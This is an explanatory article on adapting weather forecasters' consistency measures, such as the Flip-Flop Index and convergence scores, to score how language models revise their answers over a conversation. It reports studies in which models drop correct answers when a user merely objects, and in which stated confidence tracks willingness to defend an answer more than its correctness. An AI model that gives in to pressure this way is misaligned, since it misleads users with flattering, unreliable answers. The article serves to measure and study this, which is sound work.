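# Scoring how language models revise their answers, using weather forecasters' measures of consistency

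## What weather forecasters measure when a forecast changes

Forecast consistency is the degree to which successive forecasts of the same event agree. Meteorologists call a marked lack of consistency "jumpiness", and they have been developing ways to measure it since at least 1990. A large language model produces a similar series of answers when a user asks it the same question several times in one conversation. With some changes, the weather measures can score how the model revises its answers.

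### Many forecasts of one event

A weather service forecasts Saturday's rain many times. Its computer model starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how that state will change. Global centres typically rerun their models every 6 to 12 hours, each time from a new estimate that includes the latest observations (Richardson, 2024, *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*). A centre that runs its model twice a day makes fourteen forecasts of Saturday's rain in the week before.

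Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2018) call such a series "fixed event" forecasts in *Flip-Flop Index*, a summary of work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The forecasts are issued at different times for the same event. Lead time is the time between a forecast's issue and the event, and it shrinks as Saturday approaches. A revision is the change from one forecast to the next.

Revisions can follow very different patterns. *Jumpiness*, guidance for forecasters from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, illustrates them with made-up temperature series. Successive forecasts of 18, 16, 16, 15 and 14°C for the same place and day form a trend, because every revision that changes the number lowers it. Forecasts of 17, 13, 16, 12 and 18°C flip-flop, because each revision after the first undoes much or all of the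 one before. A single sudden change, as in 17, 16, 15 and then 22°C, is a jump, and those four numbers don't show whether the next forecast will confirm or reverse it.

A single reversal means little. When three successive forecasts all differ, the second revision either continues in the direction of the first or reverses it, and according to ECMWF each happens about half the time. Flip-flopping is informative when it persists or when the swings are large.

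### Ensembles, and what consistency means for them

Small errors in the starting estimate can grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. Forecast centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes the current set-up, which has 50 members with deliberately perturbed starting states and model physics, plus one unperturbed member, the control forecast. The ensemble runs four times a day, and two of those runs reach 15 days ahead. The control forecast alone gives only rain or no rain for Paris on Saturday, but if 17 of the 51 members forecast rain there, the ensemble puts the chance at one in three.

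An ensemble can change a lot and still be consistent with the previous one. Richardson gives the example of a Monday ensemble in which a tropical cyclone makes landfall somewhere along the Texas coast. If Tuesday's ensemble narrows the landfall to one stretch of that coast, the two are consistent, because new observations have ruled out some of Monday's possibilities and added none. If Tuesday's ensemble instead puts the landfall in Florida, the two are inconsistent, because some of Monday's members should have shown a Florida landfall if it was a real possibility. If Wednesday's ensemble then returned to Texas, the whole ensemble would have flip-flopped.

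### Hurricane Laura

Something similar happened with Hurricane Laura in August 2020. The storm crossed the Caribbean, entered the Gulf of Mexico and made landfall in Louisiana at 06:00 UTC on 27 August. *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) traces the ECMWF ensemble's successive forecasts of where the storm would be six hours before landfall.

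The earliest forecasts, up to the first run of 21 August, put the most likely landfall on the central and eastern Gulf coast. The run twelve hours later moved it west, with wide uncertainty. From 22 August to the start of 24 August, successive runs alternated between the western and the more central Gulf coast. From midday on 24 August, they consistently predicted a western landfall. The storm's actual path lay at the eastern end of the predicted range.

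A small shift in the predicted track along that coast mattered a great deal. In *Hurricane Laura and its threat to the United States*, Magnusson, Lang and Majumdar describe how, on 25 August, Houston was in the middle of the predicted tracks and local officials had to decide whether to order a mass evacuation of a city with roughly seven million residents. The chaotic evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005 had led to more than 100 deaths. The US National Hurricane Center considered all the latest model runs and moved its forecast slightly closer to Houston, but not onto it. Officials evacuated the local barrier islands but issued no mandatory order for greater Houston. Laura came ashore in southwestern Louisiana as a category 4 hurricane, and Houston had only minor effects.

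The ensembles of the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction did not swing to the same degree over Laura. Richardson and colleagues found that, across three Atlantic hurricane seasons, the cases where one centre's forecasts jumped most were generally unremarkable at the others. They suspect that the jumps come from defects in individual models, or from chance effects of having too few ensemble members, more than from the weather itself. This evidence suggests that jumpiness depends largely on the forecasting system, which is a good reason to measure it separately for each system.

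### The vocabulary of accuracy

Forecasters measure a forecast's accuracy separately from how far it moved. For yes-or-no events, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and weather services average them over many forecasts.

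A Brier score means little without something to compare it with, since rain is easy to forecast in a desert. Skill is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run average:

skill score = (reference score − forecast score) / reference score

If quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day earns an average Brier score of 0.20 and a forecaster earns 0.15, the forecaster's skill score is 0.25. A skill score of zero would mean the forecaster did no better than quoting the long-run frequency, and a negative score would mean they did worse.

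Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70 should be wet. The same test applies to forecasts of quantities. If a forecaster names values and gives each a 25% chance of being exceeded, about a quarter of the outcomes should exceed them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models name such values for a simulated strategy game. When the models forecast 150 game turns ahead, outcomes exceeded those values 55.8% of the time on average.

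The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30, which is worse. The absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring, is not a proper score. The same forecaster would then expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would learn to overstate.

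### Why consistency gets a measure of its own

All these accuracy scores require the outcome, but consistency can be measured from the series of forecasts alone, before the event or even if no instrument ever records it. Richardson counts this as a practical advantage, because observations of severe weather are often sparse and different regions record it in different ways. It would also be useful with language models, because people often ask them questions that have no agreed answer or that will not be settled for years.

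Accuracy scores can also miss flip-flopping. The *Flip-Flop Index* tutorial for scores, a Python library of forecast measures, demonstrates this with 10,000 artificial series of temperature forecasts and a second set whose errors are the same size but alternate in sign from one day to the next. The two sets have identical mean squared errors at every lead time, but the Flip-Flop Index, which measures back-and-forth movement, exceeds 1 degree in about 19% of the first set and 85% of the second.

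ECMWF's guidance opens with the line "Customers dislike jumpy forecasts", and Richardson reports that users regularly raise the matter in their feedback to the centre. Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021), in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*, give the example of someone who plans a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40% and a trip to the museum otherwise. Successive forecasts of 30%, 50% and 30% make that person switch to the museum and then back to the picnic. Emergency managers face the same problem at much greater expense. *Spare change*, an article on evaluating revised forecasts, adds that users may lose trust over time.

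Griffiths and colleagues found forecasters reluctant to change a published forecast if they saw a risk of having to change it back, and ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* still advises against sudden "U-turns". But a forecast that never changes may not reflect new observations, and Griffiths and colleagues treat too much stability, like too little, as a possible sign of trouble. They use their index alongside measures of skill rather than in place of them.

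### From weather runs to conversational turns

Suppose a user asks a language model for the chance that a bill will become law by June. The model flip-flops if it answers 70%, then 40% when asked again later in the conversation, then 65%. In another conversation, the model answers 70%, the user objects, and the model drops to 30% and stays there. This one-way change under pressure is called capitulation. A measure of back-and-forth movement gives the second conversation a perfect score, so it cannot be the only measure.

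In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues waited until a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then presented a coherent argument for a wrong option. The rate at which seven frontier models abandoned their correct answers ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. Such a rate measures how often answers change, but not what happens in the turns that follow. It can also mislead when the first answer might have been wrong, because the standard flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike (*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 2026).

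The table pairs weather forecasting terms with their counterparts in a conversation. The pairing is an adaptation and does not come from the meteorological literature.

| Weather forecasting | Conversation with a language model |
|---|---|
| Event | Question |
| Model run | Turn at which the model answers the question again |
| Forecast | Answer, preferably with a probability |
| Lead time | No exact counterpart; the turn number supplies the order |
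| Ensemble | Several answers sampled at the same turn |
| Control forecast | One sampled answer |
| New observations | An evidence turn: a user message with information that bears on the answer |
| Observed weather | The correct answer, or the eventual outcome |

Some rows in the table fit better than others. Ensemble members differ because meteorologists perturb the starting state and the model physics to reflect known uncertainties, whereas sampled answers differ because the program picks words partly at random, and nothing guarantees that their spread matches how uncertain the model ought to be. ECMWF also notes that the control forecast is more skillful on average than any perturbed member, but no sampled answer has a similar advantage over the others.

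The most serious mismatch between weather forecasts and conversations is in the information behind each revision. A later forecast normally draws on more data, so some revision is desirable, and later forecasts are better on average. However, in a year of pressure forecasts for northern Europe, ECMWF found that a run 12 or 24 hours older beat the latest one about 15% of the time at two days' lead and about 40% of the time at six days. A later turn in a conversation may add no information. The user may repeat the question or send a pressure turn, a message such as "Are you sure?" that challenges the answer without giving a reason or a fact. Weather models have no equivalent of a pressure turn, because their runs don't depend on how the public reacted to the previous forecast.

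A large revision after a pressure turn should therefore be interpreted differently from one between two weather runs. The user has given no reason for the revision, but it might still be an improvement, because a model that works through the problem again can catch its own mistake.

Even true information does not guarantee that a model's second answer will be better. In one part of their study, Lee and colleagues asked models for a forecast, revealed a true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact appreciably changed the true probability, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how far to move. Across all the questions, their second forecasts were on average no more accurate than their first. Researchers therefore have to test whether a language model's later answer is better, rather than presume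 it as they usually can with weather forecasts.

### Whether anyone has done this already

Seven searches of a preprint server and the wider web, as of December 2026, found no published work that scores conversations with a revision index from weather forecasting. This is not very surprising, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which proposes its own stability measure, describes research on forecast stability as developing in parallel in meteorology, economics and operations research, with the earliest systematic treatment in meteorology.

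The Flip-Flop Index is most likely to be confused with the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2023), which has little in common with it except the name. The experiment compares a model's first answer with its last, so a conversation that goes from A to B and back to A counts as no flip, even though that is what meteorologists mean by a flip-flop.

*Model vs. User* (2026) uses a calculation closer to the Flip-Flop Index. It scores how closely a model's replies match a given set of values, then averages the absolute change in that score from one turn to the next. This resembles the index's first step but omits the second, which subtracts the range of the series to avoid penalising a trend. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and scores of 2, 3, 2, 3 both average a change of 1 per turn, though only the second series reverses direction.

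Other studies share part of the aim. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) scores consistency over several follow-up turns with a measure that accounts for early stability and for recovery after a change. *TRACER* (2026) tries to detect early when a dialogue about something like a hotel booking is going to fail, and one of its five running indicators is an oscillation score. *AICON* (2026) applies a flip-flop index to ordinary weather forecasts from a machine-learning model. Its version of the index also counts movement away from the value eventually analysed, so unlike the Australian index, it can be calculated only once the outcome is known.

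*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) is the closest parallel to weather forecasting in its use of new information. It gives models information about events from after their training data ends and compares the resulting revisions with those of human forecasters.

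## Setting up conversations in which a changed answer can be interpreted

A model's answer may move from 70% to 40% because of a new fact, pressure from the user, a slight difference in the question it answered, or random sampling of words. No formula applied afterwards can separate these explanations, so the conversation has to be designed to separate them. Most of the six steps in this procedure come from published experiments on language models, but combining them to score flip-flops is an adaptation.

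### Fix the question

Every turn should ask for the same quantity, in the same words and on the same scale, as with fixed-event forecasts. For example, each turn could ask for "the probability, from 0 to 100, that the bill becomes law by 30 June". If the third turn instead asks whether the bill "will pass", the model may answer about a vote in one chamber, and the series would mix forecasts of two different events.

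Users also change what they want. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 414 tasks. In one, the user is pricing four bags, which cost $300 in total, and then suggests two bags instead. If the user goes ahead with the change, the correct answer becomes $150, so a model that switches to it has not flip-flopped. If the user drops the idea, the answer should stay at $300, but models often got such cases wrong. Among the errors that appeared only after a rejected suggestion, about 60% contained the rejected content. A test script should therefore avoid mentioning alternatives in passing.

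When a turn in the script accidentally changes the question, the model's answer usually shifts sharply at that turn, and in the same direction in nearly every conversation that uses the script, even though the turn supplies no evidence.

Models can also mix up which claim a probability refers to. Guo and Cui (2026) checked for this in *BeliefScope* by asking for the probabilities of a claim and its opposite, which should add up to roughly 100%. Naming the claim beside each answer field noticeably reduced the mismatch for Gemma3-12B. It also corrected the direction in which that model appeared to respond to evidence about the opposite claim. Llama3.1-8B remained inconsistent with or without these labels.

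### Label every turn before the test

The label records what the user's message adds. Guo and Cui separate evidence from pressure, and Chen and colleagues separate clarifications from accepted and rejected changes. The five labels in the table combine and adapt these two schemes.

| The message adds | Example | Revision it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain re-ask) | "What is the probability now?" | None beyond sampling noise |
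| Pressure | "Are you sure?" | None from the pressure itself, though rechecking may correct a mistake |
| Sound evidence | "The committee approved the bill this morning." | A move in the direction of the evidence, larger for stronger evidence |
| Misleading evidence | An invented poll of senators | None if the model can tell that the claim is false or irrelevant; otherwise some movement may be reasonable |
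| A changed requirement | "I meant by December, not June." | A new answer, which starts a new series |

The pressure row assumes that an objection carries no information of its own, which is open to dispute.

Real messages often mix evidence with pressure, as in "the committee approved it, so you're obviously wrong". Guo and Cui separate the two by writing four versions of each of 36 scenarios: with neither evidence nor pressure, with evidence only, with pressure only, and with both. Evidence and pressure always favour the same conclusion. The effect of pressure is the average of the difference it makes without evidence and the difference it makes with evidence. The effect of evidence is calculated in the same way.

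The "no pressure" version needs care because it can also influence the model. Guo and Cui tried two such versions. In one, a stakeholder took no side but encouraged the model to weigh the evidence. In the other, the stakeholder was present but gave no such guidance. Pressure had an effect on Qwen3-8B's recommendations of −0.04 measured against the first version and +0.26 against the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers would have missed the effect if they had used only the first version.

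Pressure turns also need a label for whether they name an answer. The SycEval benchmark reported that models give way more often when an objection comes before their answer than after it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) noted that, at the two mildest levels of objection, only SycEval's early objections named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five conditions tested. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* likewise found almost no correlation between ten models' rankings when the user asserted the opposite answer and their rankings when the user only challenged them.

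Instructions about format can distort results in the same way. Gupta and colleagues moved a request to reply with a single letter out of the objection and into the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave way 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often. The wording also changed slightly, but in a second experiment they moved an identical sentence and still found an effect in one of two models. It is safest to put the same instruction in the same place at every turn.

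For turns that present evidence, someone other than the tested model should decide in advance which way the evidence ought to move the answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used sentences that human annotators had already marked as strengthening or weakening a conclusion. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that inference. Introducing the same sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 model set-ups. If a script mixes the two phrasings, differences in the credibility of the source will look like differences in how well the model updates.

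The label should also record how strong the evidence is. In simulations where they knew the true effects, Guo and Cui could not tell a model that underused strong evidence from one that responded fully to weak evidence if they left out the strength of the evidence.

### Balance the items

A balanced test includes questions the model first gets right and questions it first gets wrong, and applies pressure towards both right and wrong answers. In two of the four resulting combinations, the user agrees with the model. These serve as controls, because a model that changes its answer even after agreement is probably reacting to the extra turn rather than to an objection.

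Testing only correct first answers can make a decline look like progress. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged models eight times on questions they had first answered correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 82.3% initially and averaged 96.3% under challenge, and the paper suggests that such gains come from models recovering from errors. But the first figure covers all the questions, while the second appears to cover only those the model first got right, on which accuracy started at 100% and then fell.

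Using only hard questions creates the opposite illusion, that the model improves as it revises. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-nano very difficult questions, of which it initially answered about 10% correctly. Its accuracy rose by about two percentage points over successive turns, even when the user kept saying "You are wrong". The researchers point out that random switching could produce this rise. A model that chose at random among four options at every turn would soon be right about 25% of the time, whatever its initial accuracy, so it would seem to improve if it started at 10% and to collapse if it started at 90%.

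A single first answer is also a poor guide to what the model usually says. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* sampled answers to each of its moral questions 21 times before any pressure. When the conversation contained an answer that the model had given in only a minority of those samples, nine of ten models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. A test that samples only once would count many of these returns as giving in to the user. Sampling the opening question several times also shows which questions the model answers differently from one sample to the next. Effects of pressure were about 40 points larger on those questions than on ones the model always answered the same way, so two tests with different shares of them will give different averages for the same model.

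Evidence should also be balanced in direction, so that half raises the probability of a claim and half lowers it. Guo and Cui did this and found that Llama3.1-8B's stated probabilities showed almost no average response to evidence, because they tended to rise after evidence for a claim but often rose after evidence against it as well. A test with only supporting evidence would have made the model look responsive. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that pressure often pushed models towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever was being asked, so in half of these questions "no" should mean keeping the original answer.

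Results should be reported separately for answers that were initially right and those that were initially wrong. Suppose a model abandons 20% of its right answers under pressure and 60% of its wrong ones. If 80% of its answers start right, the overall rate of change is 28%. If only half start right, the rate is 40%, although the model behaves identically. Pooling can also hide a real effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that moving the format instruction reduced the share of correct answers abandoned from 54.7% to 42.8%, while the rate of corrections barely changed. The pooled figure fell by only 5 points.

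### Add comparison arms

An arm is a version of the test that differs from the main conversation in one respect. At least four are useful.

The simplest control asks the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations. The model has no memory of its earlier answers, so the variation between them measures sampling noise. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, compared this control with a five-turn conversation and with a single question. The design is sound, but the study used only 15 questions per model in the conversations. Across the fresh repeats, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.327 on the first ask to 0.005 on the second and stayed near zero. Separate conversations can't improve on one another, so this trend points to chance or to a fault in the scoring, though Harshavardhan treats it as a natural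 improvement that conversation suppresses.

A fresh conversation also hides the model's previous answer, and that alone affects how often the model changes its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then asked again with its first answer either shown or hidden. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. To measure the effect of pressure, it is therefore better to compare against the same conversation without the pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* does this by replaying each conversation with only the user's challenge deleted. If a model changes 30% of its answers with the challenge and 12% without it, the challenge accounts for 18 percentage points.

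Long conversations need a neutral version of equal length for comparison. He and colleagues repeated 500 mathematics questions without challenging the answers, and accuracy varied by only 0.2% to 2.8% across turns. But Chen and colleagues found that two harmless clarifications lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points across eight models. Without neutral turns, a researcher would attribute that loss to whatever else the user said.

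Another arm gives the model all the evidence in a single message. A model that uses evidence consistently should reach about the same answer as it does when the evidence arrives piece by piece. In the study by Chen and colleagues, average accuracy was 91.7% when one message contained the whole task and 55.4% when the same information was spread over several turns, even though the user never changed their mind. A poor final answer after a long conversation may therefore have little to do with pressure or the last piece of evidence.

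The last arm presents the same evidence in a different order. Several studies have found that order matters when it shouldn't:

- In simulated trials, strong evidence followed by weak evidence sharply lowered models' conviction probabilities, even when the prompt told them to update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities (*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026)).
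- *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether a finding moves a model's belief further when it comes first than when it comes later, and the effect it measures is the same before and after the model's final stage of training.
- *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a conventional statistical model that received the same observations. The statistical model ended in the same state whatever the order, but the language model did not.

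The arm that reorders the messages is especially useful for interpreting flip-flops. If supporting and opposing evidence alternate, a good forecaster's probability will swing, and the index will record that as back-and-forth movement. Grouping the supporting evidence before the opposing evidence should reduce the number of swings but leave the final probability about the same. If the swings still occur at the same points in the conversation, the evidence probably isn't causing them. Some messages can't be moved. A correction, for example, makes no sense before the report it corrects.

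### Choose how to obtain the answer

The simplest form of answer is a label, such as "yes" or "no". Labels are easy to score, but they hide how much the model's confidence changed. A model keeps the label "yes" if its probability for "yes" falls from 95% to 55%, but switches to "no" if that probability falls from 51% to 49%. Results can also depend on the form of the label. Guo and Cui found that evidence affected Qwen3-8B more than pressure did when the model chose between "support", "uncertain" and "oppose", but that pressure had the larger effect when it recommended an action. Researchers should choose one form before the test and keep to it.

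A stated probability carries more information, and the weather measures require one. Its main weakness is that models favour extreme values. If the first answer is 100%, supporting evidence can't raise it, and the series looks stable only because the answer is already at the top of the scale. Jhang reduced this problem by asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them. Answers at the ends of the scale became less common in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most cases the measured response to evidence also shrank, by as much as 13.7 points, so single and averaged estimates should not be mixed in one series.

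Stated probabilities may also measure something other than belief. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models and found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand behind its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher numerical confidence between 51% and 68% of the time, where 50% would be chance. For one model on one test, over 98% of the stated values were 100. A fall in stated confidence after an objection might therefore mean that the model has become less willing to defend its answer, without judging it any less likely to be true.

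Wording also affects the scores, but less. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, two phrasings of the request for confidence gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 (*Look It Up* (2025)). *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence made the scores less stable than rewording the request for the answer did. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses a quick check that keeps the answer fixed and asks for the probability that it is right and then, separately, the probability that it is wrong. If the two probabilities sum to far from 100%, small revisions in the main test mean little.

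Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, including the pieces that stand for each answer. In Kumaran's experiments, they separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, scoring 62% to 80% on the same measure. They also show gradual changes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the probability of a model's first answer through a series of challenges, including those that don't change the answer. But many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, and the raw values often need rescaling before they match how often the answers are right.

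Repeated sampling works with any model. The researcher runs the same turn several times and calculates the share of samples that give each answer. The choice of words must be partly random because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, a model that gives way in 20% of samples can appear never to give way under a setting that always picks the likeliest words. The settings should also match across models. When Guo and Cui used the same settings for Qwen and Llama, the difference in how the two models responded to evidence shrank for probabilities and labels and reversed for recommended actions. Llama gave the same label in all three samples only 48.6% of the time, against 97.9% for Qwen, so a series built from single samples would contain far more accidental flip-flops for Llama.

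Researchers know little about whether asking for a probability changes later answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the request for confidence and found no change in accuracy, though the request did modestly shift the internal probabilities of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. That experiment doesn't appear to have covered later turns. But in a medical simulation, asking a model for a diagnosis and then for a justification seemed to move it from caution towards belief (*Ask WhAI* (2025)). Models also change their answers less when they can see their earlier ones, so a visible "70%" might well keep the next answer close to 70%.

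The solution is to ask in a copy of the conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) does this after each turn, so that neither the question nor the reply enters the main conversation. Reading token probabilities also adds nothing to the conversation. Comparing conversations that include the stated probability with others where it appears only in a copy would show directly whether asking changes later answers. If the aim is to measure what a user experiences, though, the answers to score are the ones the user sees.

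### Fix the number of turns

A flip-flop requires at least three answers, and every conversation in a comparison should have the same number. The Flip-Flop Index divides back-and-forth movement by the number of answers minus two. Answers of 70%, 40% and 70% score 30 points. If the conversation continues with seven more answers of 70%, the score falls to 3.75, although the user saw the same swing. A simple count of reversals tends to have the opposite bias, because longer conversations give a model more chances to reverse.

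Choosing a conversation's length in advance prevents another error. A tester who stops as soon as the model gives in can't see whether it would have changed back, so every change looks like capitulation. The study by Li, Krishnan and Padman avoids this by always running eight challenges, in random order. Most of the models that often gave in later returned to the correct answer in many of those conversations.

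Refusals and unfinished replies should count as missing answers. Dropping them shortens the series, and treating them as unchanged makes the model look steadier than it is. In one experiment by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's replies reached the length limit 21% of the time with one placement of the format instruction and 38% with the other. The scoring counted a reply cut off before its answer as not giving way. Gupta and colleagues could rule this out as the explanation for their result only because they had recorded how often replies reached the limit.

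## Scoring swings in a single sequence of answers

Once the question, the turns and the scale are fixed, each conversation yields a short series of comparable answers. The standard deviation can't show whether the answers swing back and forth, because it doesn't depend on their order. For example, the probabilities 60, 80, 55, 85 and 70% have the same standard deviation as 55, 60, 70, 80 and 85%, but only the first series swings. Meteorologists have proposed several measures that take the order into account, and these can rank the same set of series quite differently.

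### The Flip-Flop Index

Griffiths and colleagues published the Flip-Flop Index in 2019. For n forecasts of one event, the formula is:

Flip-Flop Index = (sum of absolute changes between successive forecasts − (highest forecast − lowest forecast)) / (n − 2)

The sum is the total distance the forecasts moved. If a series only rises or only falls, this sum exactly equals its range, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Subtracting the range therefore leaves only the extra movement from changes in direction.

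The scores library's tutorial on the index of Griffiths and colleagues includes a series of temperature forecasts of 21, 23, 18, 20, 26, 25 and 28°C. The successive changes are 2, 5, 2, 6, 1 and 3 degrees, totaling 19. The range is 28 − 18 = 10, so the index is (19 − 10) / 5 = 1.8°C. A steadier series with the same endpoints, 21, 23, 23, 24, 25, 26 and 28°C, scores zero.

The calculation is the same for a language model's probabilities. Answers of 60, 80, 55, 85 and 70% change by 20, 25, 30 and 15 points, a total of 90. The range is 30, so the index is (90 − 30) / 3 = 20 points. The highest possible score is the full width of the scale, 100 points for probabilities, which a model would reach by answering 0, 100, 0, 100 and 0%.

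Griffiths and colleagues explain the index using people who act when a forecast crosses some threshold, like the picnic planner with a limit of 40%. If the five probabilities above were forecasts of rain, the planner would cancel the picnic at the first one and never reconsider, because all five are above 40%. Someone who cancels only at 75% would change plans four times. The index adds up these changes of plan over every possible threshold, leaving out the first change at each one because even a forecast that moves permanently from one side of a threshold to the other has to cross it once.

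| Thresholds between | Times the answers cross them | Crossings after the first | Width × extra crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 60% | 2 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| 60 and 70% | 3 | 2 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| 70 and 80% | 4 | 3 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 80 and 85% | 2 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The last column adds up to 60, and dividing by 3 gives 20 points again. With three forecasts, the index equals the width of the range of thresholds at which people change their minds twice. The picnic planner's forecasts of 30, 50 and 30% therefore score 20 points.

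This calculation weights every threshold equally, as if people's thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Griffiths and colleagues call the index very generic for this reason and suggest that users with a particular decision to make may want their own version. If a model's answers are used for one known decision, the natural adaptation is to count only the crossings of that decision's threshold after the first. The picnic planner's count for the series above would be zero.

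Sampling noise alone produces a score above zero. If a model's answers are drawn independently from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected index is about 2.8 points for three answers, 3.6 for five and 4.4 for ten. Longer conversations therefore raise the score when the movement is noise, but they lower the score from a single swing, so no simple correction can adjust for differences in conversation length.

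### What a score of zero can hide

In a capitulation such as 90, 10, 10, 10 and 10%, the changes between answers add up to 80 points, which equals the range of the answers, so the Flip-Flop Index is zero. A steady drift through 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10% also scores zero. If the claim was true, both conversations ended with a badly wrong answer despite getting the best possible score. Even the highest flip rates that Nikeghbal and colleagues measured are compatible with an index of zero, provided the models never went back to their first answers.

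A model's score gets worse if it gives in and then corrects itself. For example, answers of 90, 10, 90, 90 and 90% score (160 − 80) / 3 = 26.7 points. A ranking based on this index alone would therefore place this model below one that gave in and never corrected itself.

A simple remedy is to adapt the method by reporting the net change (the last answer minus the first) alongside the index. The net change is −80 points for both the capitulation and the drift, and zero for the recovery. The largest single revision then distinguishes the capitulation (80 points) from the drift (20 points).

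The index also doesn't depend on when a swing happened. The series 70, 40, 70, 70, 70 and 70, 70, 70, 40, 70 both score 10 points, although a late reversal leaves the user less time to notice and ask about it. Griffiths and colleagues dealt with timing by splitting week-long series of wind forecasts into windows of three forecasts. In southern Australia in the winter of 2020, the wind-direction version of the index reached 30° in 9% of cases for forecasts issued seven to five days ahead, and in 3% of cases for each of the two later windows, five to three days ahead and three days to one day ahead.

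Windows that share only an endpoint can miss a reversal at that endpoint. If the answers in a conversation are 70, 70, 40, 70, 70, then turns 1 to 3 contain only a fall and turns 3 to 5 only a rise, so both windows score zero. Because most conversations are short, scoring every run of three consecutive answers is safer.

### Answers on a circle

Some quantities wrap around. Wind directions of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but the ordinary formula would treat the difference as 340°. The Circular Flip-Flop Index replaces each difference with the smaller angle between the two directions. It replaces the range with the smallest sector that contains all the forecasts, up to a limit of 180°. Griffiths and colleagues give the formula as:

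Circular Flip-Flop Index = (sum of angles between successive forecasts − the smaller of 180° and the sector containing all forecasts) / (n − 2)

The limit is 180° because a change of that size reverses a pilot's choice of takeoff direction on a runway pointing in practically any direction. On a north–south runway, for example, a pilot taking off into the wind only needs to know whether the wind has a northerly or a southerly component. A forecast that keeps turning the same way can therefore still flip-flop. Seven forecasts that start at 360° and advance by 40° each time, ending at 240°, turn through 240°. Their index is (240 − 180) / 5 = 12°, which is above zero because some pilots would have switched runway ends and then switched back.

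A language model's answers are circular when they are times of day or months. If a model's successive answers for when a shop's delivery arrives are 23:00, 01:00 and 23:00, the ordinary index is 22 hours. Converting each hour to 15° gives a circular index of 30°, or 2 hours, which describes the swing more fairly. This use of the circular version is an adaptation.

### Convergence scores

The US National Weather Service has its own measure, the Ruth–Glahn forecast convergence score, in which 1 is perfect and values near 0 indicate many large swings. Ruth, Glahn and colleagues (2009), in *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age*, calculate it from four terms, using a threshold for the smallest change that matters:

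convergence score = (T1 + T2) / (T3 + T4)

- T1 is the number of forecasts, after the first, that either changed by less than the threshold or moved closer to the next forecast.
- T2 is the distance between the first and last forecasts, divided by the threshold.
- T3 is the number of possible changes, n − 1.
- T4 is the sum of all the absolute changes, divided by the threshold.

No forecast follows the last one, so the formula uses the observed outcome as the next value. Testers without a correct answer could omit the last revision from T1 and lower T3 by one, but the result would no longer be the published score.

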